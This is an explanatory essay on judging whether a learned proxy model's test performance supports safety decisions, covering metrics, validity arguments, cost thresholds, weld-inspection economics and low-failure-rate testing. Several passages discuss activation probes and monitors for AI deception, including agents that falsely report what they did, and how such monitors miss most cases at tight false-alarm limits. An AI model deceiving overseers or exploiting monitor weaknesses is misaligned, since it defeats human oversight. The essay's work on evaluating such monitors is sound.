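# Deciding when a learned model's proxy performance is reliable enough for safety decisions

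## What a test score must show before a safety decision can rest on it

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Engineers, doctors, forecasters and AI developers use such models in place of measurements that would be slow, costly, dangerous or impossible to make. A model used this way is a *proxy model*, and the real quantity or outcome it stands in for is the *target*. If people could check a proxy model against the target in every case, they wouldn't need the model, so they check it on *reference data*, cases whose answers they already know. They use the result, the model's *proxy performance*, to judge how well it will do on cases whose answers nobody knows. The difficulty is deciding when that judgement is sound enough to base a safety decision on.

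### Why a model stands in for a measurement

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps explain what the protein does. To measure the shape, a laboratory has to produce the protein in quantity, purify it, prepare a suitable sample and collect good data, and any of these stages can fail (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, 2021). Measuring one structure takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), which presented a model that predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence alone. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, holds more than 260,000 (*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*). The database of AlphaFold's predictions holds hundreds of millions, colour-coded by the model's confidence in each part of the chain (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues,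 *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, 2025). For most proteins, then, a prediction is the only structure anyone has. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues concluded that the predictions speed up experiments but do not replace them (*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, 2023).

The other example comes from AI. A company that runs a language model may want to know whether a user is preparing a cyberattack, or whether the model is deceiving its user. Having a second language model read every conversation might double the running cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, which Google DeepMind now uses in its Gemini models. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A *probe* is a very small model trained to turn those numbers into a score for,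 say, "this request is an attack". The activations already exist, so the probe is the only extra cost. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compares a probe for deception to a car's "check engine" light. The paper's probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason. Whether 90% is good enough depends heavily on what the probe is used for.

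### The basic measures

Suppose a company runs an AI agent 1,000 times and 20 of the runs are deceptive. A detector flags 45 runs, of which 15 are deceptive and 30 are honest. Its *accuracy*, the share of all runs it classifies correctly, is 96.5%. It misses 5 of the 20 deceptive runs, a *false negative rate* of 25%, and flags 30 of the 980 honest runs, a *false positive rate* of about 3%. A detector that flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy, 98%, because 980 of the runs are honest, but it would miss every deceptive run.

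Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that leaving out the threshold is a problem because operators deploy a score with one, usually under a tight limit on false alarms.

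A probe with a near-perfect AUROC can still miss most of what it is meant to detect when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false reports, in which an agent misstates what it did, on 332 runs, 37 of which contained such a report. The AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless turns (single steps in a run) would raise an alarm, the probe caught only 7 of the 37. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

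The 5% false-alarm rate is per turn, and runs in this benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, more than half of honest 16-turn runs would set off the alarm at least once. Turns in one run are surely not independent, so the real figure could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the 5% alone. Gao does the same calculation for ten chances at 5% each and gets 40%. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of 38 positive cases at its fixed threshold.

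When the target is a quantity rather than a yes or no, the usual measure is *squared error*, the difference between the predicted and true values, multiplied by itself and averaged over the cases. A flood forecast that is two metres off counts four times as heavily as one that is one metre off. *R²* rescales squared error so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 sociology competition in which 160 models predicted life outcomes for 15-year-olds. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off in the family.

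*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a model gives each of a large set of scans a less than 1% chance of showing a tumour. If the model is well calibrated, fewer than 1% of those scans should show one. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability it gives would halve its stated risks but leave its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the ranking.

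Evidence suggests that a model that does well on one of these measures can't be relied on to do well on the rest. In CSET-funded work, a Stanford laboratory used five measures of reliability to evaluate more than 500 image models on tasks involving animal species, cancer and land use. Nearly every change to the training improved one measure and left the others about the same. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a different, broader task, which improved all the measures but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

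### From test cases to future cases

Every one of these numbers describes cases that somebody has already looked at. The standard way to get from there to new cases is the *holdout method*: set some reference data aside, build the model without it, then test on it. Write f for the model, xᵢ for the input in test case i, yᵢ for its true answer, and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong output (in the simplest version, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise). The *empirical error* is the average penalty over the n test cases:

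R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The *expected error* is the average penalty over the whole population from which the test cases came, including all the cases nobody has seen:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute a model's expected error, so the empirical error, which can be computed, has to serve as an estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together make it a good estimate.

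The test data must be independent of the model. Training on the test cases breaks this independence, and so does using them to adjust settings. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* makes this point by calling independence a "warranty". Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their probes on one set of prompts and measured errors on another, with no prompt in both. Test data can also leak gradually, which is harder to stop. For years researchers tuned their methods to ImageNet, a famous set of labelled photographs, so the field as a whole had in some sense seen the test.

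The test cases must also be independent draws from one distribution, and future cases must come from that same distribution. No test can confirm this directly. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and well-known models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs. The gap was smaller for newer models, which had had more time to adapt to the old test, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the photographs were gathered rather than to years of tuning. If a deliberate copy of a test set can shift results that much, a test score deserves more suspicion in a hospital or factory that never tried to resemble the test set. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the theory of machine learning has traditionally assumed one unchanging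 distribution, but in real applications the distribution inevitably changes. Such a difference between tested cases and cases in use is called *distribution shift*.

Finally, there must be enough test cases. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge redrew their test set at random many times from the same data, and the winning model for school grades changed in more than half of the draws. This had little effect on the main finding, because every model had done badly, but it would seriously undermine a decision that depended on which model was best.

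These three conditions are sufficient, but weaker versions will do for some purposes. Even when all three hold in full, they establish only an average over a population. They don't establish whether that average is low enough or whether it measures the right thing.

### Adequate for what?

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that it makes little sense to ask whether a model is good, or even accurate, before saying what someone wants to use it for. In her view, a model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose.

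Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane brings. Its purpose is to predict whether the water at particular places on the US coast will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. Suppose one surge model is 30 centimetres too high except near the hazardous level, where it is nearly exact. Another is off by only 5 centimetres on average but is badly wrong at the hazardous level. The first model is better for warning people, even though the second is more accurate overall.

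In Parker's account, adequacy also depends jointly on the target, the user, the method of use, the circumstances and the goal. A surge model that works for trained forecasters with good measurements of the storm may fail with poorer measurements if one of its simplifications amplifies the particular errors in them. A large error in one component may also be harmless because another component, or a correction that forecasters apply afterwards, cancels it out. An evaluator can therefore check a model's accuracy piece by piece, but judging its adequacy often means assessing the model and the way it is used together. There is usually more than one way for a model to be adequate, which makes it harder to say in advance how well any single component should match observations.

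An evaluator can find out whether a model predicts a wind farm's output closely enough by trying it on a sample of ordinary days. Parker calls this direct testing. Many safety decisions have to rely on indirect testing instead. For example, it would be unacceptable to breach a reactor to test whether a model correctly predicts the spread of radioactive material, so the evaluator might test the model on how other substances spread in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor sits among hills, success may not count for much.

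Parker notes that the required likelihood of success can also vary with the importance of the purpose, and evaluators should take more care where wrongly accepting a model would do serious damage.

This may ask too much. The philosopher Joel Katzav made roughly that objection about climate models. He argued that nobody can establish that they predict long-term change to within a set margin, and proposed judging them on whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replies that identifying real possibilities is just another purpose, and an easier one to achieve. That seems right, and it gives evaluators a useful option. If they can't show that a model is adequate for the purpose they wanted, they can look for a more modest purpose for which they can. But Parker does not supply a rule for adding up the evidence. Evaluators tend to collect several encouraging findings and declare the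 model adequate, without explaining why those findings are enough.

### Arguing from a score to a decision

Educational testers have faced this problem for decades, because a school that admits pupils on a test score needs some reason to think the score reflects more than skill at that test. In a paper revised in 2026, Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the testers' *argument-based* account of validity, which treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. The score and further assumptions must together imply the conclusion. An evaluator defines the inference, states the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The evaluator may have to repeat these steps.

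Suppose a company wants to conclude that the probe Zhang and colleagues tested will catch most false reports by the company's own agent, with false alarms held to 1% of harmless turns. For the benchmark result to support this, the company's tasks must resemble the benchmark's, the benchmark's labels must be right, there must be enough deceptive runs to measure a catch rate, and that rate must be high. The evidence for these conditions is mixed at best. The tasks ran in simulated everyday apps, a language model assigned the labels by three votes per run, and only 37 runs contained a false report. The probe also did not read the agent's own activations. The researchers replayed transcripts from a Gemini model through a different, openly available model and applied the probe to that one. At the 1% setting, the probe missed 30 of the 37 runs, so the evidence would not support the company's conclusion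 even if the other conditions held. The results do support a narrower conclusion, that the replayed activations carry a signal that separates runs with false reports from other runs in this benchmark. That might justify using the probe alongside other checks, but not relying on it alone.

Gao applies this kind of narrowing to activation monitors by defining three fixed levels of evidence, each more demanding than the last. At the first level, the activations contain a usable signal. At the second, they add information beyond what a monitor could get from the visible transcript. At the third, an alarm with a locked threshold stays within its false-alarm limit and has enough evidence behind its detections. Of the four settings Gao examined, two reached only the first level, two reached the second, and none reached the third.

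Narrowing the claim a test score is used to support can also remove the part a safety decision needs. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that ImageNet error rates do not carry over to other sets of photographs, while the ranking of models mostly does. That ranking may be enough for a researcher tracking progress, but it is close to useless for someone deciding whether to let a model clear scans unsupervised, since the best of several models can still miss too many tumours.

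Interpreting a test score correctly does not settle what to do with it. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the decision as a further inference with its own conditions. They require the decision rule to reflect the value of the possible outcomes, treat different groups fairly, and not cause wider harm compared with other rules.

Someone who has to approve a proxy model needs to know more than its test score. How accurate must the model be, given the harm each kind of mistake would do? How much testing would it take to show that accuracy? Is the model accurate about what the decision depends on, or about something easier to label? On which cases is it accurate, and do they include unfamiliar cases and the rare ones where a mistake does serious harm? How were those cases chosen, and did the choice depend on the model's own output?

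## How accurate the model must be, given costs, base rates and existing practice

A proxy model is accurate enough for a decision if acting on its output leads to better results than the alternatives. That depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, how common the condition is, and how well people already manage without the model.

### When to act on a probability

Suppose a model gives a probability p that a weld is cracked, and an engineer has to decide whether to repair it. Repairing a sound weld is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Leaving a cracked weld alone is a false negative, with cost C_FN. If the engineer orders the repair, the weld is sound with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the engineer leaves the weld alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Repair is the better choice when

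(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the *action threshold*, the probability above which it pays to act:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Each cost is the extra expense of a wrong decision compared with the right one. If a repair costs £1,000 and an unrepaired crack would cause £48,750 of damage, C_FP is £1,000 and C_FN is £47,750, because missing the crack saves the price of the repair. The threshold is then about 2%, so the engineer should repair a weld that has a 3% chance of being cracked. The threshold is higher when false positives cost more than false negatives. In an example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), they cost four times as much and the threshold is 80%.

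The threshold can also differ from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that earns 2% of a legitimate card payment and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

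None of this works unless the probabilities are calibrated. If 10% of the welds to which the model gives a 1% probability of a crack are in fact cracked, an engineer with a 2% threshold will leave all those cracks in place. For one fixed threshold, the model only has to be calibrated at that threshold, since the decision depends only on whether a case scores above or below it (*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, 2025). An operator who distrusts the probabilities can instead try many thresholds on cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total cost (*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning*, 2020). But that total depends on how common positive cases are in the data, so the chosen threshold may be badly wrong in a place where the condition is rarer.

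The formula also assumes a choice between two actions, made separately for each case. A team with time to check only 50 alarms a day will check the 50 with the highest scores, whatever p* is. For rationed decisions, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends other measures, such as the share of the top K cases that are real. Doctors often have a third option, ordering a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for this situation. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats at once above the higher one.

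### Rare conditions

Suppose a monitor checks conversations with an AI system for signs that someone is preparing a cyberattack. It flags 99% of the conversations that involve an attack (its *sensitivity*) and 1% of the harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 involves an attack, a million conversations include 100 attacks, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

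Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, because it would only raise the number of real alarms from 99 to 100. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are real to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the base rate.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. There are 101 false alarms for each real one, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile if catching an attack is worth more than 101 times the cost of a false alarm. If an alarm costs £10 of an analyst's time, checking every alarm is worthwhile if an attack would do a little over £1,000 of damage. If the company instead cuts off the customer, and cutting off an innocent customer costs £5,000, the attack would have to do about £505,000 of damage. This is a good reason to follow a cheap monitor with a more expensive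 check before taking drastic action. A second language model that read only the flagged conversations would read about 1% of the traffic.

Base rates affect stated probabilities in the same way. Reference data often contain far more positive cases than the model will meet in use, and Elkan shows how to correct for the difference. It is easiest in odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its absence:

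new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in the reference data)

Suppose half the reference cases are attacks, and the model correctly gives a conversation a 99% chance of being one, or odds of 99 to 1. In a setting where one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1. The odds that this conversation is an attack are then 99 to 9,999, or a probability of roughly 1%. This correction assumes that only the base rate differs between the two settings, so attacks look the same in both, as do harmless conversations.

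### The expected cost of a weld-reading model

Builders X-ray welds in pipelines, bridges and pressure vessels, and an inspector checks each *radiograph* (X-ray image) for defects. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) trained an image model to classify weld radiographs. They took it as settled that a model can do this, and asked when using one would be the best choice.

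They answer with *model risk*, the expected cost of relying on a model. When the possible states and outputs form a short list, the risk of a model m is

R_m = Σ_s Pr(s) Σ_o Pr(o | s) × I(s, o)

Here s is the true state of the weld and o is the model's output. Pr(s) is the base rate of each state, and Pr(o | s) is how often the model gives each output for welds in that state. I(s, o) is the loss from whatever people do in response to the output, given the true state. A model whose output nobody uses carries no risk beyond the expense of developing it, however inaccurate it is.

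The test set had 246 radiographs. *Porosity* means gas bubbles in the metal, and *lack of penetration* means the weld metal does not reach all the way through the joint.

| True state | Model: lack of penetration | Model: cracking | Model: porosity | Model: no anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cracking | 0 | 62 | 0 | 2 |
| Porosity | 1 | 0 | 37 | 7 |
| No anomaly | 0 | 1 | 4 | 72 |

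The model classified 231 radiographs correctly, or 94%. That figure counts minor and serious mistakes equally. It also comes from a test set in which 69% of the welds were defective, a far higher rate than any builder could sustain. Calculating the cost separately for each true state of the weld keeps that unrealistic rate from affecting the result.

Reading a radiograph by hand costs £350. The cost of a failure is uncertain. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that a failure has about a 75% chance of being minor, such as a leak, and costing around £50,000, and a 25% chance of being major, such as a rupture, and costing £240,000 on average. The mean cost is 0.75 × £50,000 + 0.25 × £240,000 = £97,500. They use the full mean for lack of penetration, half of it for cracking and a tenth for porosity.

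| Defect | Repair | Mean cost if left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Cracking | £1,000 | £48,750 |
| Porosity | £500 | £9,750 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,000 | £97,500 |

The comparison covers three ways of working. In the manual one, an inspector reads every radiograph and is assumed to make no mistakes. In the automated one, the builder repairs whatever defect the model reports, and pays for a second repair if the defect turns out to be of another kind. In the hybrid one, the inspector looks only at the welds in which the model reports cracking or lack of penetration, and the builder follows the model on the rest.

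### Why 60 out of 60 is not enough

The model recognised lack of penetration in all 60 cases. At face value, the automated option then costs £3,000 per weld, the price of the repair, and the manual option £3,350. But 60 correct answers don't show that the error rate is zero. Di Francesco and colleagues start from a *uniform prior*, which treats every possible set of error rates as equally likely before the test. Its effect is to add one imaginary case to each column, so that the row 60, 0, 0, 0 becomes 61, 1, 1, 1. The estimated chance that the model will call such a weld sound is now 1/64, about 1.6%, and the expected cost of the automated option is

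(1/64 × £97,500) + (1/64 × £4,000) + (1/64 × £3,500) + (61/64 × £3,000) ≈ £4,500

The first term, for welds that the model classifies as sound, is about £1,520. This makes manual inspection cheaper by more than £1,100 per weld, although nobody has seen the model classify a defective weld as sound.

The result depends on the prior. If the prior adds half an imaginary case to each column, the automated option costs about £3,770 and manual inspection is still cheaper. If it adds a tenth of a case, the automated option costs about £3,160 and becomes the cheaper one. Sixty cases are too few to settle the choice when people reasonably disagree about the prior.

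The accuracy the decision requires is easier to calculate. Dropping the inspector saves £350 per weld, and each missed lack of penetration costs £97,500 less the £3,000 repair, or £94,500. Ignoring the small cost of wrong repairs, automation saves money only if the model misses fewer than 350 in 94,500 of these defects, or 1 in 270. The corresponding limits are about 0.7% for cracking and 3.8% for porosity. The model missed 2 of 64 cracked welds (3%) and 7 of 45 porous ones (16%), so its test results on those defects are too poor. Its results on lack of penetration may be good enough, but there are too few to tell. Under the uniform prior, about 270 correct answers in a row on welds with this defect would have made automation the cheaper option.

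### Why the hybrid can still win

Di Francesco and colleagues get these expected costs per radiograph:

| True state | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The porosity figures do not follow from the published counts and prices, which give about £2,150 for the automated option and £2,030 for the hybrid. Manual inspection is still by far the cheapest option for porosity.

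Manual inspection is the best choice for every kind of defect, and the hybrid is best for sound welds. The builder doesn't know beforehand which welds are defective, so they have to pick one method for the whole project. The hybrid saves £306 on each sound weld and, if the three defects are equally common, loses an average of £1,666 on each defective one. Its savings outweigh its losses when more than 1,666 / (1,666 + 306), or about 84.5%, of welds are sound. The published thresholds are 87.2% if every defect is a crack and 82.4% if every defect is porosity. Correcting the porosity figures lowers the overall threshold slightly, to just under 84%.

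The inspector in the hybrid never sees a weld that the model has called sound, so the hybrid misses exactly as many defects as full automation does. It is cheaper on sound welds because the inspector catches some false alarms before the builder pays for needless repairs. In a project with 1,000 welds, of which 900 are sound and the rest are split equally among the three defects, the hybrid would save about £109,000 compared with manual inspection, based on the published costs. It would also leave about seven defects in place, most of them porosity, while a perfect inspector would leave none.

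### What more testing is worth

More testing might show that the model is better or worse than it now appears. The *value of information* is the amount by which such evidence lowers the expected cost of the decision. It equals the expected cost of the best option now minus the average cost of the best option once the evidence is in. Evidence that would not change the choice has no value by this measure. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) makes the same point about non-destructive evaluation (NDE), where inspections add value only if they change what somebody does.

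Di Francesco and colleagues calculate how much it would be worth to know the model's error rates exactly, which is called the value of perfect information. No real test can reveal them exactly, so the figure is an upper limit on what a test is worth. They draw thousands of possible error rates from the range that the 246 results allow, find the cheapest option for each, and average the costs.

Further testing on sound welds is worth nothing, because the hybrid is the cheapest option for them at any plausible error rate. For welds with lack of penetration, there is roughly a one in five chance that the model's true miss rate is below the break-even point, in which case the builder could drop the inspector and save up to £350 per weld. Averaged over all the possibilities, further testing is worth up to £5,107 per 100 welds with this defect, so the builder should turn down any higher quote.

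That limit is probably too high. The same calculation gives about £3,300 if the failure cost is fixed at its mean of £97,500. The published figure seems to include the benefit of knowing beforehand whether a failure would be minor or major, which no test of the model could reveal. The calculation also lets the builder choose a method for each type of defect, even though the purpose of the inspection is to find out the type. For a real project, the analyst would have to compare the methods over the expected mix of welds. Testing would be worth most where two methods cost nearly the same over that mix.

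The inspector is assumed to be perfect, so the money doesn't come from preventing failures either. For these welds, testing can at best justify replacing the inspector with something almost as reliable and £350 cheaper, which is a legitimate reason to test but a commercial one.

### As low as reasonably practicable

ALARP, in the weld paper's title, stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the level to which British law expects employers to reduce risks. Di Francesco and colleagues consider a model's risk to be at that level when further verification would cost more than the benefit it brings. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, is stricter. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the risk it removes. Under this test, which comes from a 1949 court case,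 a measure can be compulsory even if its cost exceeds its benefits.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, at 2003 values of £1,336,800 per death and smaller sums for injuries. The regulator then multiplies this by a *disproportion factor*, which it thinks is unlikely to exceed 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. HSE has no formula for the factor, but its inspectors have used rules of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

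Such a factor makes a large difference to the choice between manual inspection and the hybrid. If the whole failure cost counts as harm, a factor of 1 (break-even) lets the builder switch from manual inspection to the hybrid once about 84% of welds are sound. That threshold rises to about 92% at a factor of 2, 94% at 3, and 98% at 10. In the project with 900 sound welds out of 1,000, the hybrid is cheaper, but even the lowest of the regulator's rules of thumb would rule it out.

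Where HSE recognises an established good practice, an employer who wants to do something else has to show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. A calculation of this kind therefore does not settle the matter. If full manual inspection is the accepted practice for a class of weld, and inspectors are as good as the study assumes, the hybrid fails this test however much it saves.

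### How far to trust the prices

The weld calculation assigns the full cost of a failure to every missed lack of penetration, as though every such weld eventually failed, but many imperfect welds presumably last as long as the structure does. Automation becomes cheaper than manual inspection for this defect if a miss costs less than about £24,000 on average, which would be true if fewer than one missed defect in four led to a failure. The ranking of the two methods depends at least as much on the assumed failure rate as on the model's test results.

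The failure costs could also be too low, because they are only financial. Even the average major failure, at £240,000, costs less than a fifth of HSE's 2003 value for a single death. If each missed lack of penetration killed one person, the model could miss at most about 1 in 3,800 of these defects, instead of 1 in 270, before manual inspection became the better choice. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a failure would cause a leak or a death doesn't know the required accuracy to within a factor of ten.

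A deeper objection is that some harms have no sensible price, and that pricing them only disguises a judgement as arithmetic. Elkan replies that costs need not be money. They can be lost time or the severity of an illness, and the threshold depends only on their ratio. A hospital that can't price a missed tumour may still be able to say that it would accept 50 needless follow-up scans to find one, which gives a threshold of about 2%. This helps, but somebody still has to choose the 50, and that person often doesn't bear the harm. HSE does put a price on deaths, but it treats the result as one consideration among several. In its view, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, and public concern may also count where the hazard is great. It also warns in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. This caution seems right, because the calculation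 is much more useful for finding out which assumptions the decision depends on than for making the decision.

### The inspector's own errors

The least realistic assumption in the weld study is that the inspector is perfect. Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they chose it to give the model the hardest possible comparison. Real inspectors make mistakes. *Human Factors Affecting Disagreements Among Interpreters* (Petrie and Hellier, 2016) describes an early study in which five certified interpreters read 350 radiographs and all agreed on only 238. If each radiograph has one right answer, at least one of the five was wrong on each of the other 112, so their average error rate was 6.4% or more. Petrie and Hellier add that interpreters disagree most about tight cracks and similar flaws, which are also the most dangerous. A review for the US nuclear regulator, *Replacement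 of Radiography with Ultrasonics for the Nondestructive Inspection of Welds* (Moran, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2010), also found that radiography depends heavily on the individual operator and detects flat flaws such as cracks reliably only under favourable conditions.

The model should therefore be compared with existing practice, which has its own error rate. For lack-of-penetration defects, full automation becomes cheaper than manual inspection if the inspector misses more than about 1.2% of them. For cracking, the threshold is about 3.8%. Both thresholds are slightly below the model's estimated miss rates of 1.6% and 4.4%, because automation also saves the inspector's fee.

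This is a strong argument for the model, but the available studies don't show how often inspectors miss defects in everyday work. The 6.4% is not a miss rate, because it covers every kind of disagreement, including false alarms and defects that an interpreter saw but put in the wrong category. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which five people searched simulated weld radiographs for 105 cracks, twice each. The best and worst performers differed appreciably in how deep a crack had to be before they noticed it. But the test deliberately included many cracks near the limit of visibility, and two of the five people were inexperienced, so the results do not give an everyday miss rate either. To learn whether its own inspectors miss more than 1.2% of a particular defect, a builder would have to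 test them and the model on the same welds, after establishing the condition of those welds in some other way.

Existing practice can also improve. In another early study that Petrie and Hellier describe, interpreters trained in a shared programme disagreed on 17% of radiographs, compared with 44% for those trained by apprenticeship. Xia and colleagues found that people missed far more flaws when each could adjust the image's brightness range, and repeated their experiment with fixed settings. Shared training and fixed settings are both probably cheaper than developing a model. The weld study also leaves out the option of having the inspector read every radiograph with the model's help. Tyystjärvi, Virkkunen and colleagues (2022), in *Automated defect detection in digital radiography of aerospace welds using deep learning*, tried a model in this role on production radiographs, where serious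 flaws are so rare and the images so monotonous that human error is a known risk. Using a model this way saves none of the £350, but the inspector still looks at the welds that the model would have passed.

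## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose a company will accept a proxy model only if it gives a dangerously wrong answer in fewer than one case in 1,000. The company tests the model on 500 cases and finds none. This is encouraging, but a model that fails once in every 300 cases would also pass all 500 tests almost one time in five. The company needs to know how many tests without a failure would be enough.

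### The rule of three

If a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

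p ≈ 3 / n

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who runs n independent tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a failure rate below p therefore takes about 3/p tests without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests with no failure, 95% confidence | Tests with no failure, 99% confidence | Tests with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
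| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |

Raising the confidence level takes fairly little extra testing, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The weld model answered all 60 test cases correctly, which at 95% confidence rules out only miss rates above about 5%.

The 95% means that a model whose failure rate is above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a model that passed is safe. If a company submits a hundred models whose failure rates are all above the limit, a few may pass, even though all of them are too dangerous to use.

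### When some tests fail

The last column of the table comes from the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. If a model fails k of n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways i of the n tests can fail. When k = 0, the sum has one term, (1 − p)ⁿ, and gives the rule of three. In 1,000 tests, no failures give a bound of 0.30%, one failure gives 0.47%, five give 1.05% and ten give 1.69%. The bound is always higher than the observed rate, but the ratio between them falls as failures accumulate. Testers who also want a lower limit usually allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one.

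If the model fails during testing and the developer fixes it, the safe course is to start the count again on fresh cases. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired software for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to rule this out. The same surely applies to a learned model, since retraining it on one mistake can change its answers to cases it used to get right.

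### Rare cases in a large test set

If a model fails on none of 10,000 randomly chosen welds, its overall failure rate is below about 0.03%. But suppose serious harm is possible only for welds in one unusual alloy, which make up 0.5% of the total. About 50 of the tests fall in this critical region, and passing all 50 shows only that the failure rate there is below about 6%. The two figures are consistent, because a model that fails on 6% of those welds and no others fails on 0.03% of all welds.

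The tester needs 3,000 clean tests on the alloy to lower its bound to 1 in 1,000. With random sampling, the tester would have to go through 600,000 welds to find that many of the alloy. *Targeted sampling* means deliberately choosing 3,000 welds of that alloy. If the tester splits the 10,000 tests evenly between the alloy and everything else, and all are clean, the bound for the alloy falls from 6% to 0.06%. The bound for the other welds rises from 0.03% to 0.06%, which seems a small loss.

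The overall failure rate then needs a correction, because the test set no longer matches the real mix of cases. The tester multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of real cases and adds the results. If the model fails 100 of the 5,000 alloy tests (2%) and none of the others, the raw failure rate is 1%. But alloys make up only 0.5% of real cases, so the estimated failure rate in use is 0.5% × 2%, or 0.01%.

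Targeted sampling helps only with groups that testers have thought of, and the cases within each group must still be a random sample of it. A tester who looks for inputs that break the model may learn a lot about its weaknesses, but the number of failures found this way is weak evidence of how often the model will fail in use. Littlewood and Strigini similarly regard software stress tests as more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability.

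### Related tests

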